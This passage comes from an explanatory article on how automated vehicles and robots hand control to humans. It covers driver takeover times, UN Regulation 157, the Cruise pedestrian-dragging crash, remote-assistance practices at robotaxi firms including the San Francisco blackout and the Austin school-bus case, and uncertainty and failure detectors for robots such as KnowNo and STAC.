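An average is also a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. Suppose half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds, and the logarithms of their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then 2.8 seconds, close to the meta-analysis average, yet 1 driver in 50 takes longer than seven seconds and 1 in 360 longer than ten. The published averages are also somewhat too short because they leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

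A car could instead set the time budget separately for each takeover. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes predicting how long the driver will need and adding a margin. A margin of about five to six seconds gave the best safety and comfort, so a driver expected to need three seconds would get about eight or nine. The scheme still needs testing on real roads, and it depends on a good prediction for each driver.

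### What simulators leave out

Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car. Simulators let researchers stage a crash safely, but participants know that nothing can hurt them, and many simulators don't reproduce the forces of braking and cornering. The sessions are also short, which gives people little opportunity to become drowsy or tired. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma calculated an average driving time of 51 minutes in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* (2021).

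They also object to the usual scenario, in which the car detects an obstacle and hands control to the driver. To give the driver seven seconds to take over at 120 km/h, the car must detect the obstacle from 233 metres away. They argue that a car that can do this reliably should also be able to brake or steer around the obstacle, so it has no good reason to hand control to a distracted person in a potentially lethal situation.

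This argument seems right for a plain obstacle such as a stopped truck. It is weaker for a scene that the car detects but can't interpret, such as police holding back traffic, because braking gains time but someone still has to decide what to do next. For roadworks and exits that are already on the map, de Winter and colleagues see no need for short notice, since the car could give the driver 20 seconds or more.

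Linda Pipkorn, then at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, ran experiments in real cars. A hidden driver in the back seat controlled the car, so the person in front believed it was driving itself. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) had 17 people play a game on a tablet until they received a request to take over, 9 to 11 seconds before a simulated road-work zone on a test track. All of them got through without hitting a cone, and they started to steer no later than when driving manually. Their speeds and accelerations were slightly higher than in manual driving, but the effect was much smaller than in simulator studies.

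Using a real car may explain only part of that difference. These drivers were travelling at about 70 km/h instead of 120, they had practised driving through the cones, and the request came several seconds before the cones were visible. In Gold and colleagues' simulator, the drivers had to stop their task and avoid a crash at the same time.

Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, also describes takeovers on public roads. Thirty drivers each received four requests during an hour's drive, and all of them switched off the automation within ten seconds each time. Even with no failures in 120 requests, the true failure rate could still be about 2.5%, or higher if each driver's four responses tend to be alike.

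Some drivers took back control before they were ready. After 72% of the requests to take over, drivers looked first at the instrument panel, where the request was displayed. Some drivers (5%) switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead. For up to 15 seconds after the request, drivers paid less attention to the road than they did in manual driving. A display closer to the driver's view of the road might reduce this delay.

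### The driver who gets no warning

In nearly all takeover experiments, drivers receive a request to take over, but a Level 2 driver may have to notice a failure without one. De Winter and colleagues cite an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of self-driving test vehicles, in which the safety driver initiated about three-quarters. Some of those drivers may have been overcautious, so this figure is not the rate at which the cars missed failures, but it suggests that the cars often issued no request when a trained observer thought they should.

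Pipkorn studied unprompted takeovers with 76 drivers on a test track. For 30 minutes, the drivers supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed almost perfectly. The vehicle ahead then changed lanes, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable car, which the system did not avoid. Trent Victor and colleagues, who first reported the experiment in 2018, counted 21 crashes.

The drivers who crashed were watching the road, and almost all of them looked surprised when the object appeared. In interviews, they said they had expected the car to deal with it. Only drivers who reported high trust in the system crashed. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel did not change how soon they steered.

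Pipkorn later repeated the event with a car that issued a takeover request 9 or 18 seconds before it would have reached the object. None of the drivers crashed, although they had been free to look away from the road. Nobody crashed in the comparison group either, where drivers steered themselves while adaptive cruise control managed the speed.

A timely request therefore seems to help a lot by making it clear that the driver has to act. But the researchers had placed the object themselves, so they knew when to issue the request. A real car cannot warn the driver about an object it has not detected, so the advantage of Level 3 over Level 2 depends on how reliably the car's monitors detect failures.

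The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine is hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and other automated systems. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to do whatever the designers could not automate. People also have to watch the machine, and Bainbridge identified several reasons why they do this badly:

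- Even a motivated person cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to something on which very little happens.
- Skills fade without practice, but the operator has to take over when something is wrong and the task is unusually difficult.
- An automatic system can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

Better automation can make the first two problems worse. Suppose a car makes ten dangerous errors a year and its driver misses 1% of them, leaving 0.1 uncaught errors a year. An improved car makes one error a year, but if its driver trusts it more and misses 10%, there are still 0.1 uncaught errors a year. Nobody knows whether attention falls that much in practice, but a lower error rate for the car alone doesn't show that the car and driver together are safer.

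*Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation and a Crash Attenuator* (NTSB, 2020) describes a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, had been driving a Model X for nearly 19 minutes. About six seconds before impact, it steered the car left out of its lane and into the paved triangle between the freeway and an exit ramp. It then sped up because there was no longer a vehicle ahead, and the car hit a crash barrier at about 71 mph.

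The driver, Walter Huang, had about six seconds to react, but the system gave no warning of the collision and he neither braked nor steered. The NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering error and to Huang's lack of response, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on the system. The distracted drivers in Gold and colleagues' study, who did hear an alarm, responded within two to four seconds on average.

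Tesla's system checked the driver's attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, which the NTSB considered a poor measure of engagement. It detected Huang's hands for 34 of the last 60 seconds before his crash, though not in the last six. Many newer cars use a camera to check where the driver is looking. A camera would probably detect someone playing with a phone, but it would not have helped the drivers in Pipkorn's study who crashed while watching the road.

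### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for Level 3 cars that keep their lane on motorways and other roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a barrier separates oncoming traffic. It took effect in 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h, and in 2023 an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes. Many countries apply it, including Japan and those of the European Union, but the United States does not.

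The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must come as soon as the car detects the problem. The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to respond, and it must make the warning more insistent within four seconds.

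If the driver still does not respond, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre. It switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². This manoeuvre may start no sooner than ten seconds after the demand, unless the car or its driving system has a severe failure, in which case it may start at once. At speed $v$, a car that waits the full ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² covers

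$$d=10v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 4}$$

This is about 200 metres at 60 km/h and 520 metres at 130 km/h. At the higher speed, the whole process takes 19 seconds.

The ten seconds would have been enough for all of Pipkorn's drivers to switch off the automation on public roads, but not for the slowest of Eriksson and Stanton's. A slow driver is less dangerous here than in Gold and colleagues' experiment, because the car must handle an imminent collision itself, by braking hard or swerving. This largely answers de Winter and colleagues' objection to giving a distracted person seven seconds to avoid a crash.

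Under the regulation, putting a hand on the wheel during a transition demand ends automated driving only if the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for instance by checking that they are looking at the road. The car must also check throughout the trip that the driver is in the seat, belted and responsive, so the driver may not sleep.

Handover is weakest when an unfamiliar situation arises suddenly. The car must then keep driving for at least ten more seconds in conditions it may not be able to handle, unless the driver responds sooner. It may slow down while it waits, which helps, but it must still interpret the scene well enough to stay out of danger.

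Few people have owned a Level 3 car. Honda leased about 100 in Japan from 2021. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later raised its top speed to 95 km/h. BMW offered a system for slow traffic from 2024. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for limited use on specified roads. In early 2026, Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, reportedly because demand was low and the system was expensive to make. Level 3 cars have therefore been driven too little to show how often owners fail to respond to a takeover request, or how often the cars should have issued one but did not.

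### Stopping also takes competence

A minimal risk manoeuvre can be dangerous in itself. A car usually has several ways to stop, and each requires different abilities:

| Manoeuvre | What the car must be able to do | When it may be dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | Stay in the lane while slowing | On a fast road, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing |
| Pull over | Find a clear space and move into it safely | When someone is beside or under the car |
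| Drive slowly to the next exit | Almost everything that normal driving requires | When a sensor or the steering has failed |

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then started to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

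Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to investigate, published its findings in January 2024. The software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and it was designed to pull over after a side impact. It had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs remained visible to a side camera. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been a collision and would not have driven on without checking.

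The mistake was to treat pulling over as a safe default when the car could not locate the pedestrian. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because it clears the road and protects the passengers from traffic behind, but it can also drag someone trapped under the car. Suppose staying put has an expected harm of 1, from the risk of a second collision and the blocked lane, and dragging someone has a harm of 1,000. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000. There is no basis for assuming the chance is that low when a car has just hit a pedestrian and can no longer locate her.

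California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing safety and Cruise's incomplete account of the crash. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change their software so that they would remain stationary after a collision in more cases. But robotaxis that stay stopped too readily can block traffic and emergency vehicles.

### Keeping a safe stop within reach

As in the Simplex architecture, a fallback must still be possible when the alarm sounds. Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone built this condition into the planner in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023). In model predictive control (MPC), a computer plans a short distance ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again from the new position. Their planner may take a step only if a safe fallback will still be available afterwards.

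The method described earlier, in which a slow language model judges an unusual scene, extends this to several fallbacks and to a delay before the car can switch to one. Let $u_t$ be the steering and braking at step $t$ of the normal plan, and $K$ the number of steps that may pass before the answer arrives. For each fallback $i$, there must be a second plan $u^i_t$, leading to positions $x^i_t$, such that

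$$u^i_t=u_t\ \text{ for } t<K,\qquad x^i_T\in R_i$$

where $R_i$ is a safe region, such as a stretch of hard shoulder, and $T$ is the end of the plan. The normal plan and the fallbacks are identical until the answer arrives, so the car does not have to choose between them before then. Among the normal plans that meet these conditions, the planner picks the one that makes the best progress.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might have 150 metres left before the hard shoulder ends. It needs 100 metres to brake gently at 2 m/s². If the answer takes three seconds, the car covers another 60 metres while it waits, so it would need 160 metres in all and could miss the shoulder. At 15 metres per second, it would need only 101 metres, 45 for the wait and 56 for braking. The planner would therefore have to slow the car before anyone knows whether the scene is dangerous.

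The fallback also has to work without the component that may have failed. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone designed one that does not use the learned perception system. They used conformal prediction to set the monitor's alarm threshold, so that the monitor detects, with a chosen probability, when perception errors exceed what the controller can tolerate. In a simulation of an aircraft steering along a runway by camera, they could certify safety in new conditions with far fewer examples than they would have needed to retrain the perception network. The certificate covers only conditions like those in the examples.

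These methods depend on a correct description of the safe regions. In the San Francisco crash, the Cruise car could reach the roadside, but its software had no record that a person was underneath it. A planner that counted the roadside as safe would also have let the car pull over.

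## Asking a remote human for help

A driverless car that has stopped safely may still need a remote helper to work out how to continue. In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. Aurora runs driverless trucks, and the other six (May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) run or develop robotaxis. Their replies are unusually detailed, but they are the companies' own accounts and omit some of the most important figures.

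### From the question to the answer

Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a van stopped in its lane with the hazard lights on. The van may be about to move, or it may stay there while its driver makes a delivery.

A vehicle can ask for help before it is stuck. Aurora's trucks send a request when human judgement would help, for instance at an unusual road closure, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo told Markey that its cars may ask even when they could confidently proceed, because a second opinion adds some safety.

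Waymo sends each request to whichever qualified helper is free. The helpers do not watch particular cars, and an exchange typically lasts seconds. Motional's cars send a description of the situation and a proposed plan, and its helpers can use the outside cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Zoox's helpers can also use audio from the car's microphones.

The helper may confirm a fact, approve the car's plan or suggest another path, such as one around the van. The car then compares the suggestion with what its sensors detect at that moment. In one example Waymo published, a car waited to take a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

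If no one answers, the vehicle has to handle the situation without help. Under Aurora's safety requirements, an unanswered request should not make the truck less safe, so the truck might pull off the freeway. If Motional's helpers cannot solve a problem remotely, the car stays stopped and the company may send someone to it.

### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

About 70 Waymo helpers were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove over four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about one helper for every 43 cars. About half of the helpers work in the Philippines. Rivers reported that the fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November. If Waymo still had 70 helpers on duty then, each would have had about 64 cars.

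How much the cars rely on these people also depends on how often the cars ask for help. All seven companies refused to disclose this figure, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. Waymo called it a trade secret, though it said that requests per mile had fallen materially. May Mobility argued that such numbers are not comparable between companies and could mislead.

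The number of helpers puts only a loose upper limit on how often they reply. If each reply took 30 seconds, 70 people working without a pause could give about 1.4 million replies a week, or one for every three miles driven. The real number is presumably much lower, but the published figures are consistent with both one reply every ten miles and one every thousand.

Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a helper answers. This suggests that the cars ask early, which gives the helper more time if the problem persists. But without the total number of requests, we can't tell how many the helpers answer. If the cars sent 100,000 requests a day and resolved 90% of them, helpers would still answer 10,000. We also don't know how often the cars were right when they resolved a request themselves.

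Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, and it credits better lane changing and avoidance. These shares don't show how the number of interactions changed. If Motional had 100 interactions a day in 2022, about 90 involved such obstacles and 10 did not. If the 10 stayed constant, the 90 fell to fewer than one. If the total stayed at 100, the 90 fell to 6 and the 10 rose to 94.

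The companies were more open about what a helper may do, and most gave some figure for latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and helper. Markey's office obtained several of these figures in follow-up correspondence.

| Company | What a helper may do | One-way latency |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst |
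| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path or, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Give advice, or prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | 150 ms within the US, 250 ms from abroad |
| Zoox | Assess the scene or suggest a path | 333 ms at worst |

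Markey's office treats the longer delays as a serious danger. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established what delay is dangerous for remote assistance. The delay probably matters little when helpers only give advice. Using overseas helpers adds a tenth of a second each way to Waymo's exchanges, which last seconds, and the car keeps control of its own braking. Tesla has more reason to worry about delay because its helpers can drive the car. With a 300-millisecond delay, a car travelling at 10 mph moves 1.3 metres before the person steering it sees the camera image.

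### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the company's account. As a precaution, Waymo's cars had asked for confirmation at dead traffic lights since early in their deployment, and the practice had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars crossed more than 7,000 dead lights, and their requests came in a spike. The helpers fell behind, and their late answers added to the congestion. According to Police1, some cars stopped in the middle of intersections.

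Waymo eventually paused its service in the area. It directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. It did not publish how many requests the cars had sent or how long they had waited.

Such a queue can build quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 helpers are free and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, so they clear 140 requests a minute. If 1,000 cars ask at once, the first 70 get answers within 30 seconds, but the last waits about seven minutes. If confusing junctions make each request take a minute, the last car waits about fourteen minutes.

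A blackout also keeps producing new requests, because a car that gets past one dead light soon meets another. Suppose $N$ cars each drive for $d$ minutes between requests, and $c$ helpers take $s$ minutes per request. The helpers can finish at most $c/s$ requests a minute, so when they are fully occupied, each car gets an answer once every $Ns/c$ minutes. The car spends $d$ of those minutes driving and $s$ being helped. It spends the rest waiting for a free helper:

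$$W=\frac{Ns}{c}-d-s$$

A negative result means that the helpers can keep up. With 1,000 cars, 70 helpers and 30 seconds per request, the results are:

| Driving time between requests | Wait for a free helper | Share of time the car spends stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Almost none | 5% |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 30% |
| 2.5 minutes | 4.1 minutes | 65% |

Doubling the frequency of requests can therefore turn a system with no noticeable delay into one in which cars are stationary almost a third of the time. The calculation assumes that a car stops whenever it asks for help, and it leaves out the traffic that stopped cars hold up, including other robotaxis.

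Zoox says it guards against this by monitoring how busy its helpers are and, if necessary, bringing in more of them, transferring requests to another centre or reducing the number of robotaxis in service. Reducing the fleet works best early, because a car already in an area where the traffic lights are out still has to drive out of it.

### The price of asking less

After the blackout, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dead traffic lights "more decisively". The update is evidently meant to reduce the number of requests for help, but Waymo did not say that cars would go ahead if a request went unanswered.

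The extra information can settle whether a traffic light is really dead. Suppose that on a normal day 1 light in 10,000 is dead, and that the car mistakes 1 working light in 10,000 for a dead one, perhaps because of glare. A light that looks dead is then really dead only half the time, so it makes sense for the car to ask. If the car knows that half the lights in the district have lost power, that chance rises to 99.99%.

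A car cannot infer from the power cut whether other drivers will take turns or whether a police officer is standing in the junction. Suppose the cars would have sent 1,000 requests, and a helper would have prevented a dangerous crossing in five cases. Abolishing the requests would spare the helpers 995 needless questions but let five dangerous crossings happen. Under the rule that weighs risk against the burden of asking, a car should accept more risk when the queue for help is long, even though the crossing is no safer.

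A better remedy would remove only the needless requests. A car could cross without asking for help when the junction is quiet and the outage is confirmed, and still ask when it detects a person in the road directing traffic. But the car has to recognise that person, and the May 2026 collision, when a Waymo lost sight of a police officer, shows how that can fail.

### When the helper is wrong

On 12 January 2026, shortly before eight in the morning, a school bus was picking up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, which require drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

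The car then sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. This is the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the helper answered.

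Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence might explain the helper's wrong answer. Waymo's helpers in the Philippines need only a local licence, but this helper was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems an unlikely cause, because the bus displayed its signals throughout, so a slightly old picture would have included them. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake.

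In an earlier case, in January 2024, a Waymo that had stopped at a junction in San Francisco began to move forward while its light was red. A moped rider lost control, fell and slid in front of the car, but neither the rider nor the moped touched it, according to a crash report submitted to NHTSA. The car reportedly moved because a remote helper had missed the red light and told it to go.

Two cases are too few to estimate an error rate. Waymo withheld its records of incidents in which remote help played a part, and Motional said it had had no such crashes or near misses.

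Helpers do not account for most of the school-bus violations either. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. In recall documents quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, it attributed the problem to the car's own decision-making. After stopping for a bus, a car could classify itself as being in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road.

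Waymo had finished installing the repair in November 2025, two months before the helper's mistake in Austin. Correcting the car's reasoning cannot prevent a remote helper from giving it a wrong answer. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported that another Waymo illegally passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026. In November, NHTSA began to examine whether the repair had been adequate, because most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

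### Why the car rarely catches the mistake

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The assurance is believable for some kinds of advice. If a helper suggests a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the path past the bus may well have been clear. The helper misread the bus's signals, and the car had requested help because it could not interpret those signals itself.

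Suppose the car puts the probability that the signals are active at $p$, and its helpers answer correctly with probability $r$. After the answer "No", the probability that the signals are active is

$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r)+(1-p)r}$$

If the car's initial estimate was a 60% probability that the signals were active, and its helpers are right 98% of the time, the probability falls to 3%. The car would still rate the signals as more likely active than not only if $p$ were greater than $r$, or above 98% in this case, and it would then have had little reason to ask for help.

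The car could still be more careful about relying on the answer. If driving past a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting a little longer, the car should go only when the probability of active signals is below 1%, so 3% is too high. It could ask a second helper. If that person also said "No", and the two helpers made mistakes independently, the probability would fall to 0.06%.

Two helpers who look at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. Asking a second helper also lengthens the queue of requests. Companies could limit this by requiring a second opinion only when the first answer permits the riskier action. A helper who tells the car to keep waiting for a bus can cause a delay but is unlikely to cause an injury.

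Training and supervision can also reduce wrong answers. When a helper makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification and requires retraining. It measures helpers on correctness and handling time, which can conflict when a scene needs a longer look.

### Moving a car that is stuck

Some problems require a person at the car. When San Francisco's new mayor celebrated his inauguration in Chinatown in January 2025, stalled Waymo cars held up traffic at least twice, and one blocked a bus full of passengers. Police officers unlocked the cars and drove them away, according to SFist's *Two Stalled Waymos Gummed Up Lurie's Chinatown Inauguration Party* (2025).

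Having officers take over the car can clear a street faster than waiting for company staff, but it takes them away from other work and requires them to know how to do it. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders. In January 2023, firefighters in San Francisco broke a window of a Cruise robotaxi to stop it from driving over their hoses.

Tesla says it lets remote helpers drive so that stranded cars can be moved quickly. Helpers may take over only when the car is almost stationary and other measures have failed. Waymo has a tool with a similar purpose, for moving a car off a fast road, but by February 2026 the company had never used it outside training. Both tools could spare a police officer a trip, but the person guiding the car sees its surroundings only through its cameras.

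A helper can be especially useful after a collision. A Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 stopped in its lane almost immediately. A helper called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb, according to the NTSB. By then the child, who had minor injuries, had walked to the side of the road. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in 2023 had pulled over without waiting for remote help. Waymo told Markey that its cars also pull over after a collision with or without a helper's confirmation. A person's confirmation would be worth waiting for if the car has lost track of whoever it hit.

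### Driving or assisting?

Waymo says its remote helpers do not drive the cars. The cars steer, brake and avoid collisions by themselves, and can reject the helpers' advice. TÜV SÜD, a certification company, audited the programme in 2025 and confirmed that it followed an industry code that separates remote assistance from remote driving. Sims at first confused the two in *Waymo admits that its autopilot is often just guys from the Philippines*, describing the cars as switching control to remote drivers, but later corrected the article.

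Markey's office argues that if cars need help often, they still rely heavily on people, even though nobody steers them remotely. Koopman said in The News International's *Waymo and Tesla cars rely on remote human operators, not just AI* that as long as people have a role in how the vehicles behave, they also have a role in safety.

The Austin case supports both descriptions. The helper did not touch the controls, and the car could have waited safely without an answer. But the car had stopped correctly, and it drove on after the helper wrongly told it that the signals were not active. Aurora requires that an unanswered request should not endanger the truck, but a vehicle also needs protection against a wrong answer.

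In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith focuses instead on what the car does while it waits. He considers it a Level 4 system if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition, but questions whether a car that simply pauses in the road qualifies. He had already spent four years urging that the SAE standard set minimum requirements for a minimal risk condition, and he argues that the blackout, which left cars standing in intersections and traffic lanes, shows why they are needed. Such requirements would prevent a company from describing every stop as safe.

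### Rules for remote help

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office, which wants policymakers to set safety benchmarks before companies expand further. Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes or switch it off remotely.

On 28 April 2026, California adopted the most significant change to its autonomous vehicle regulations since it first allowed driverless cars in 2018, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026). The new rules set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*), so the state can regulate the work without first deciding whether it counts as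 driving.

Other provisions deal with emergencies. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and police may cite a company for its cars' traffic violations, according to the California DMV. Local officials can also electronically order driverless vehicles out of an area, and the company must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes, according to The Robot Report. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations*.

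In another blackout, an order of this kind could keep more cars from entering the affected streets. It would be less useful for cars already there if they had to ask for help at every junction on the way out. A company that used the same staff to help its cars and first responders would also have to put first responders ahead of the cars in the queue, because a seven-minute backlog is fourteen times the permitted delay.

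Companies must now also report immobilised vehicles to the DMV. These reports should reveal many of the cases where help came too late or did not work. They would not include the school bus incident in Austin, because the car drove on after it requested help and received an answer.

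## Robots that ask for help

A robot that handles objects may need help because its instructions are unclear, or because it understood them and is failing anyway, for example by dropping a cup. Researchers have developed separate methods for the two problems and tested them mainly in laboratories and simulators.

### Which bowl?

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model that plans the robot's actions may confidently choose the metal one. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use this example to introduce KnowNo, which applies conformal prediction to the planner's choices:

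1. The language model receives a text listing the objects in view and the instruction. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program reads the probability of each letter. Comparing whole sentences would favour short ones, because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability.
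3. The program keeps every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. The threshold $\hat q$ comes from 400 earlier scenarios in which a person marked the right step.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

Here is an invented example with three options and $\hat q=0.75$, so that an option needs at least 25% to stay on the list:

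| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Plastic bowl in the microwave | 50% | 93% |
| Metal bowl in the microwave | 38% | 4% |
| Plastic bowl in the drawer | 12% | 3% |
| Result | Two remain, so the robot asks | One remains, so the robot acts |

If the model had given the metal bowl 80% and the plastic one 15%, the robot would have heated the metal bowl without asking. The guarantee allows such failures up to a rate the user chooses. A stricter target might lower the threshold to 10%. The robot would then ask in this case too, but it would also ask more often when its best guess was right.

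A task with several steps can fail because of one wrong step. KnowNo therefore scores each past task by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, and sets the threshold so that the guarantee covers the whole task.

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on real robots. One sorted toy food by a person's tastes, which it knew only in part, and another worked in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with a simpler rule, which adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence passes a set level. They tuned this rule to produce correct plans as often as KnowNo did.

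| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | Tasks with a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting, simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting, no help | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo reached its targets with fewer requests than the simpler rule, but it still often asked for help. The robot asked in 67% of the kitchen tasks, and the help raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points. Most requests therefore did not turn a wrong plan into a correct one, although some of the unaided successes may have been lucky guesses about an ambiguous instruction. With GPT-3.5, an older model, 87% of KnowNo's plans were still correct, but it had to ask for help in 86% of tasks to achieve this.

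The guarantee assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text describes every relevant object. It also covers only the plan, not whether the robot carries it out. The kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, so it failed to carry out a correct plan in about one task in nine.

Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) penalises the planner during training whenever more than one option remains, and reports far fewer requests while keeping the guarantee. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys other methods, which separate ambiguity from difficulty. This helps because a user can easily say which bowl they meant, but may not be able to help a planner that can't work out how to reach it.

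### Noticing that an attempt is failing

A robot's policy is the program that turns camera images into movements. Many robots learn their policy by imitating human demonstrations. Such a policy typically plans a short sequence of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again.

Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, use the overlap between successive plans to detect erratic behaviour. If the robot plans 16 movements and carries out 8, the last 8 of the old plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Their detector, STAC, measures the difference $D$ between the two at every replanning step $i$ and adds up the results:

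$$\eta=\sum_i D(\text{old plan}_i,\ \text{new plan}_i)$$

A robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side, so two of its plans can differ even when nothing is wrong. STAC therefore samples many possible plans at each planning step and compares the distributions between steps. It raises an alarm when the total difference exceeds the level that 95% of successful practice runs stayed below.

In one simulated task, two robots had to close a box. They succeeded in 91% of attempts with familiar boxes and 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. With the unfamiliar boxes, STAC caught 99% of failures, on average 15 seconds into the attempt, and raised false alarms on 7% of successes. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm on every attempt.

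STAC cannot detect a failure when the robot moves smoothly and consistently but puts an object in the wrong place. In tests dominated by such failures, it caught only 44% of them. Agia and colleagues added a model that watches the video and judges whether the robot is making progress. The combined system, Sentinel, caught 93% of these failures, but its false alarm rate was seven percentage points higher.

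On a real robot that pushed a chair, Sentinel caught all ten failures, after 9.6 seconds on average, and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. Ten failures is a small sample, since a detector that catches only 75% of failures would still catch all ten about 6% of the time.

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, found STAC much less practical. It took 1.45 seconds per decision on their hardware, and in nearly all their simulated tests it raised the alarm later than the average successful attempt would have finished. Their method, FAIL-Detect, learns from successful attempts alone. Its best version uses a flow model to convert each observation into a code, and treats an unusually long code as a sign of trouble. This takes about 0.04 seconds. The alarm threshold changes during the task, because a code length that is normal while the robot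 grasps a towel may be abnormal while it folds one.

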